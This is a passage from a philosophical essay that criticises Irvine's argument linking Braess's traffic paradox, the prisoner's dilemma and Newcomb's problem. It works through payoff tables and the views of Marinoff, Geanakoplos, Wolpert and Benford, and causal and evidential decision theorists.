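Marinoff accepts that the models are similar, but he argues that they function differently and that these differences reveal differences in structure. He says the Cohen–Kelly queuing network has a hidden, finer structure that distinguishes it from both Braess's paradox and the prisoner's dilemma, and he cites a separate paper of his own on the queuing paradox for this claim. If the claim is right, Irvine's first two links both fail, because his argument connects Braess's paradox to the prisoner's dilemma only through the queuing network.

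The dominance test gives this conclusion some independent support, because the queuing network is not a dilemma at the service rates Kameda considers. The support is only partial, since the network does pass the test with faster servers. Unlike the roads, the queues have random waiting times, so a customer can compare only the routes' average times. A sceptic about Irvine's chain could use this difference against it, but people who care only about averages face the same kind of choice in both networks.

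Marinoff also thinks the reduction of the dilemma to Newcomb's problem, by Brams, Lewis and others, is seriously flawed. He has changed his mind since his thesis, where he saw an advantage in treating the dilemma as a special case of Newcomb's problem because that would explain why the two puzzles divide people in such similar ways.

However, the thesis had already listed several differences. One is that Newcomb's player can at worst gain nothing, while a prisoner can lose their liberty, but this matters little because Lewis's version with money removes it. A more important difference is that the being has unlimited funds and so neither gains nor loses by the player's choice. The player can't exploit the being or be exploited by it, and the two have no joint outcome to improve, whereas the prisoner's dilemma is a problem because both players lose.

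Marinoff's last and strongest claim is that Braess's paradox cannot solve Newcomb's problem, whether through Irvine's chain or in any other way. This claim needs its own argument, because someone could accept that every link in that chain fails and still compare Braess's roads directly with Newcomb's boxes.

Marinoff again separates Newcomb's problem from Braess's paradox, the queuing paradox and the prisoner's dilemma in *Paradoxes of Rationality, Probability and Utility*, a 2026 collection of 25 years of his work. Irvine does not appear to have answered him in print. The only work PhilArchive lists as citing Irvine's paper is Marinoff's reply.

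## Newcomb's problem as a game with one player

Even if the rest of Irvine's argument holds, its last step must connect a game for several people to a choice that one person makes alone. Irvine answers that Newcomb's problem is the one-player case of the general result about inefficient equilibria.

But a one-player game can't have the inefficiency found in Braess's paradox. With no other players' choices to consider, a Nash equilibrium is the best outcome the player can get. If it were Pareto-inefficient, the player could do better.

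With only one driver, the connecting road shortens the trip, so Braess's paradox vanishes and does not turn into Newcomb's problem. In the example designed for 4,000 drivers, a lone driver needs about 45 minutes by either old route and just over a second by the route that uses the connecting road. In Braess's own network, a lone driver needs 61 minutes without the connecting road and 31 with it.

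With only one player, Newcomb's problem has no inefficient equilibrium on either the causal or the evidential view. Two-boxing may seem to be one, because $1,000 is a poor result when $1,000,000 was possible, but the two camps disagree about whether $1,000,000 was possible for this player. On the causal view, a player whose opaque box is empty can get only $1,000 or nothing, so $1,000 is the best result available. On the evidential view, one-boxing is the better choice, so two-boxing is not an equilibrium. The equilibrium can be inefficient only if someone else chose what went into the box.

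### The predictor as a second player

Suppose, then, that the predictor is a player who wants only to be right.

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | You: $1,000,000; predictor: right | You: $0; predictor: wrong |
| You take both boxes | You: $1,001,000; predictor: wrong | You: $1,000; predictor: right |

Taking both boxes is your dominant option, and the predictor does best to expect it, so that pair of choices is the only Nash equilibrium. It is Pareto-inefficient, because if you took one box and the predictor foresaw that, you would have $999,000 more and the predictor would still be right.

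Irvine's general result therefore covers Newcomb's problem, but with two players instead of one. The game is still not a prisoner's dilemma, because the predictor has no dominant option and loses nothing at the equilibrium. Its best prediction depends on what you do.

Governments may face a similar game. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) describes an example from the philosopher John Broome in which the public plays the predictor. Expanding the money supply raises employment if the public does not expect it and causes inflation if the public does. Leaving the money supply alone causes a recession if the public expected an expansion, and otherwise changes nothing. Expanding is better for the government whatever the public expects, so the public expects it, and the result is inflation, which the government likes less than no change.

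In Weber's own game, the player thinks there is some probability that the predictor can still change the contents of the opaque box after seeing the choice. Two-boxing gains $1,000 for certain but loses $1,000,000 if the predictor has that power, so a player who maximises expected money takes one box once the probability reaches 0.001. If the player is sure that the contents are fixed, the result is the same as in the table. In either case, the predictor is right every time and needs no track record, because it can work out the choice from the player's beliefs.

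The table alone doesn't show that two-boxing is rational, because the test for a Nash equilibrium holds the prediction fixed while your choice changes. One-boxers object to this step because they think that if you take one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it. Newcomb's predictor also has a record of foreseeing one-boxers, which would be impossible if the predictor expected everyone to take both boxes.

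### An extra option that leaves its owner poorer

The economist John Geanakoplos found a closer parallel to Braess's paradox, although he compared Newcomb's problem with game theory in general rather than with roads. His paper *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* (1996) starts from the known fact that an extra attractive option can make a player worse off. For example, an executioner who wants to surprise a prisoner would do better to commit to a random schedule. If he stays free to change his mind, the prisoner takes that into account and the surprise fails. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the dominant option, but having that option changes what the predictor expects.

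Without the second row of the table above, you can only take one box, the predictor expects that, and you get $1,000,000. With the second row, you get $1,000. Similarly, opening the connecting road gives 4,000 drivers a dominant new route and lengthens their journeys from 65 minutes to 80. In both cases, the harm comes from how others respond to the new option. If the visible $1,000 appeared only after the predictor had filled the opaque box, you would leave with $1,001,000, just as the first driver to use the connecting road gets home in 40 minutes.

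Geanakoplos holds that his analysis requires "psychological games", in which payoffs may depend on beliefs as well as actions. The table does not need them because the predictor acts on its belief by filling the box or leaving it empty. But it does require an assumption about what the predictor wants, which the usual statement of the problem leaves out.

Newcomb's player would gain by giving up the second box in advance, just as drivers would gain if someone closed the connecting road. According to the forum post *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, even causal decision theorists agree that anyone who can commit to one box before the prediction should do so, since the commitment causes the predictor to put the million in. Johnson quotes similar advice from Simon Burgess, who recommends committing to one box at the first stage and taking both at the second. So a two-boxer can consistently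 wish that the second box were not on offer. But the advice to commit comes too late for someone already standing in front of the boxes, who is like a driver reaching the junction when the road is open.

### Two games under one name?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the usual statement of the problem treats two different games as one. In the first, the predictor sets the probability of each prediction given each choice, and the player sets only the probability of each choice. Against an accurate predictor, this player should take one box. In the second, the predictor sets the overall probability of each prediction, and the player chooses independently of the prediction. This player should take both boxes.

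Nobody can play both games at once. If the choice is independent of the prediction, the predictor is as likely to expect two boxes from someone who takes one as from someone who takes two. Its success rates with the two kinds of player therefore add up to 100%, so a predictor that correctly predicts 99% of two-boxers correctly predicts only 1% of one-boxers. The only exception is a player who is certain to make one of the choices. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has a single correct answer once someone specifies the game, and that the predictor's exact accuracy is a distraction.

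Their analysis has only two variables, the choice and the prediction, so it leaves out a third possibility, that something else, such as the player's character, influences both. In Nozick's similar example of a man with two possible fathers, the common influence is a gene. A predictor who can read character could be right about everyone, even though the choice has no effect on what is in the box. The player would be less independent of the prediction than the second game requires, but causal decision theory requires only that the choice not influence the box's contents.

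If Wolpert and Benford were right, Irvine would still have to show that Newcomb described the game in which two-boxing is dominant, because his comparison depends on that game.

### Past frequency and probability

Irvine's stated reason for two-boxing is about evidence. In the sentence Johnson quotes, Irvine abandons the assumption that "past observed frequency is an infallible guide to probability". He thinks that abandoning it also means abandoning the claim that Newcomb's problem is a paradox of rationality.

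The assumption is certainly false, since a fair coin can land heads ten times in a row. But the case for one-boxing does not need it. Let F₁ be the probability that the opaque box is full given that you take one box, and F₂ the probability that it is full given that you take both. The evidential formula favours one box when:

$1,000,000 × F₁ > $1,000,000 × F₂ + $1,000

This simplifies to F₁ − F₂ > 0.001, which is the same 50.05% threshold if the predictor is equally accurate about both choices. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, therefore treat a very high success rate as useful for dramatising the problem but not essential to it.

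A one-boxer can therefore be very sceptical about the predictor's record. Suppose you think there is only a 1% chance that the predictor's 99% success rate has any bearing on today's prediction, and that otherwise the prediction is unrelated to your choice. The difference between F₁ and F₂ is then 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098. This is nearly ten times the difference at which the two choices have equal expected payoffs, and one-boxing is still better by $8,800 on average.

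To justify two-boxing by doubts about the evidence alone, Irvine has to hold that the choice changes the probability of a full box by less than one part in a thousand, which would make the predictor's record almost worthless as a guide to this case. In the sentence Johnson quotes and in the summary in his own curriculum vitae, Irvine denies only that the record is infallible.

George Schlesinger did take a position this strong. According to Weber, he argued in 1974 that no amount of past success could make a player more confident in the predictor, and he considered free choice inherently unpredictable. This position would be enough to justify two-boxing, but it becomes harder to believe as the predictor's record grows. Leslie (1991) imagines someone who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as possible, with the predictor right every time. If the predictor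 had been guessing with an even chance of being right each time, the probability of such a run would be less than one in 10^6,000. Leslie adds that the grounds for opening both boxes could still seem as strong as ever. That is true of the dominance argument, but not of an argument that rests on doubting the predictor.

Such doubts would also weaken the Braess side of Irvine's comparison. Braess's six travellers have no dominant route, so each has to estimate what the other five will do, and the obvious evidence is the traffic on previous days. If past choices are not evidence of future ones, the travellers have little reason to expect the equilibrium that produces the paradox.

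Some versions of Newcomb's problem rule out this doubt. Maitzen and Wilson (2003) quote one in which the player is practically certain that the predictor will be right this time. Irvine could reply that nobody could be entitled to such certainty, but then he would be rejecting the problem instead of solving it.

Causal decision theorists don't need to question the predictor's record, since their theory recommends taking both boxes even if you are 99% sure that the predictor has foreseen your choice. A side bet would show how this position differs from dismissing the record. Suppose that after you take both boxes, but before you open the opaque one, someone offers you an even-money bet of $10 that it is empty. A causal theorist who trusts the record expects to gain $9.80, while someone who thinks the record is worthless has no such reason to accept.

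The stronger denial would not help us choose between the two theories either because, as Sobel pointed out about the prisoners, the theories disagree only if the choice is evidence.

### Why the one-boxers are richer

The best-known evidential reply to two-boxers is to ask why they aren't rich. With a 99% accurate predictor, two-boxers average $11,000 and one-boxers $990,000, which is odd if two-boxing is the rational choice.

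Bourne and Caddick Bourne collect causal theorists' answers to the taunt. David Lewis, following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, said that "riches were reserved for the irrational". The predictor fills the box for people who would choose badly, but this doesn't make their choice a good one. James Joyce, another causal theorist, thinks the taunt changes the subject. A two-boxer who asks a one-boxer why she didn't take the $1,000 already knows why two-boxers are poor. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think neither side can persuade the other, because each has good reasons only by its own standards. Each can make the other look absurd, they argue, without showing that the other is irrational.

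Braess's paradox gives the causal answer some support. Imagine two towns with the same traffic and the same roads, except that one also has the connecting road. Drivers there need 80 minutes, while drivers in the other town need 65. The faster drivers save time because their town lacks the connecting road, not because they choose more wisely. A two-boxer can likewise say that one-boxers do better because they usually face a full box.

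The comparison is less helpful within a single town. A driver who avoids the shortcut needs 85 minutes, five more than the neighbours who take it, so anyone can see that avoiding it is slower. In Newcomb's problem, people who turn down the dominant option regularly leave with more money than people who take it. In an ordinary traffic jam, nobody who turns it down does better than those who take it, which may be why Braess's paradox has no equivalent of the one-boxers.

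### Drivers who reason alike

It takes only a small change to the network to create that disagreement. Suppose that each of the 4,000 drivers can either take the shortcut or toss a coin between the old routes. The drivers think so much alike that each is almost certain that the others will make the same choice. One driver's expected journey times, in minutes, are approximately:

| | The others toss coins | The others take the shortcut |
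|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 65 | 85 |
| Take the shortcut | 40 | 80 |

A causal theorist takes the shortcut because it saves 25 minutes if the others toss coins and five if they don't. An evidential theorist treats her own choice as evidence of what the others will do. She expects a journey of about 65 minutes if she tosses a coin and about 80 if she takes the shortcut, so she tosses the coin. The two theorists now disagree as they do in Newcomb's problem.

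Doubt about the evidence matters more here than it does in Newcomb's problem. If *p* is the probability that all the others choose as this driver does, the expected journey is 85 − 20p minutes with a coin toss and 40 + 40p minutes with the shortcut. The evidential formula favours the coin only when *p* is above 75%, so a driver who was 70% confident would take the shortcut on either theory.

Some game theory does allow for players who are alike. Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* defines a kind of equilibrium in which the players' actions may be correlated. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the Pareto-optimal equilibrium of this kind is for both players to cooperate. For the drivers, the equivalent of cooperating would be to toss coins. Spohn acknowledges that such equilibria seem to conflict with ordinary assumptions about causes, and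 he tries to reconcile the two by including the agent's own decision situations in the causal picture.

The accepted explanation of Braess's paradox leaves open which theory these drivers should follow. Third Bit describes every driver as making the same calculation at the same time, but each treats the rest of the traffic as fixed. This is reasonable for strangers whose choices are independent. Drivers who know that they are alike have to decide whether to treat the traffic that way, just as Newcomb's player has to decide whether to treat the contents of the box as fixed.
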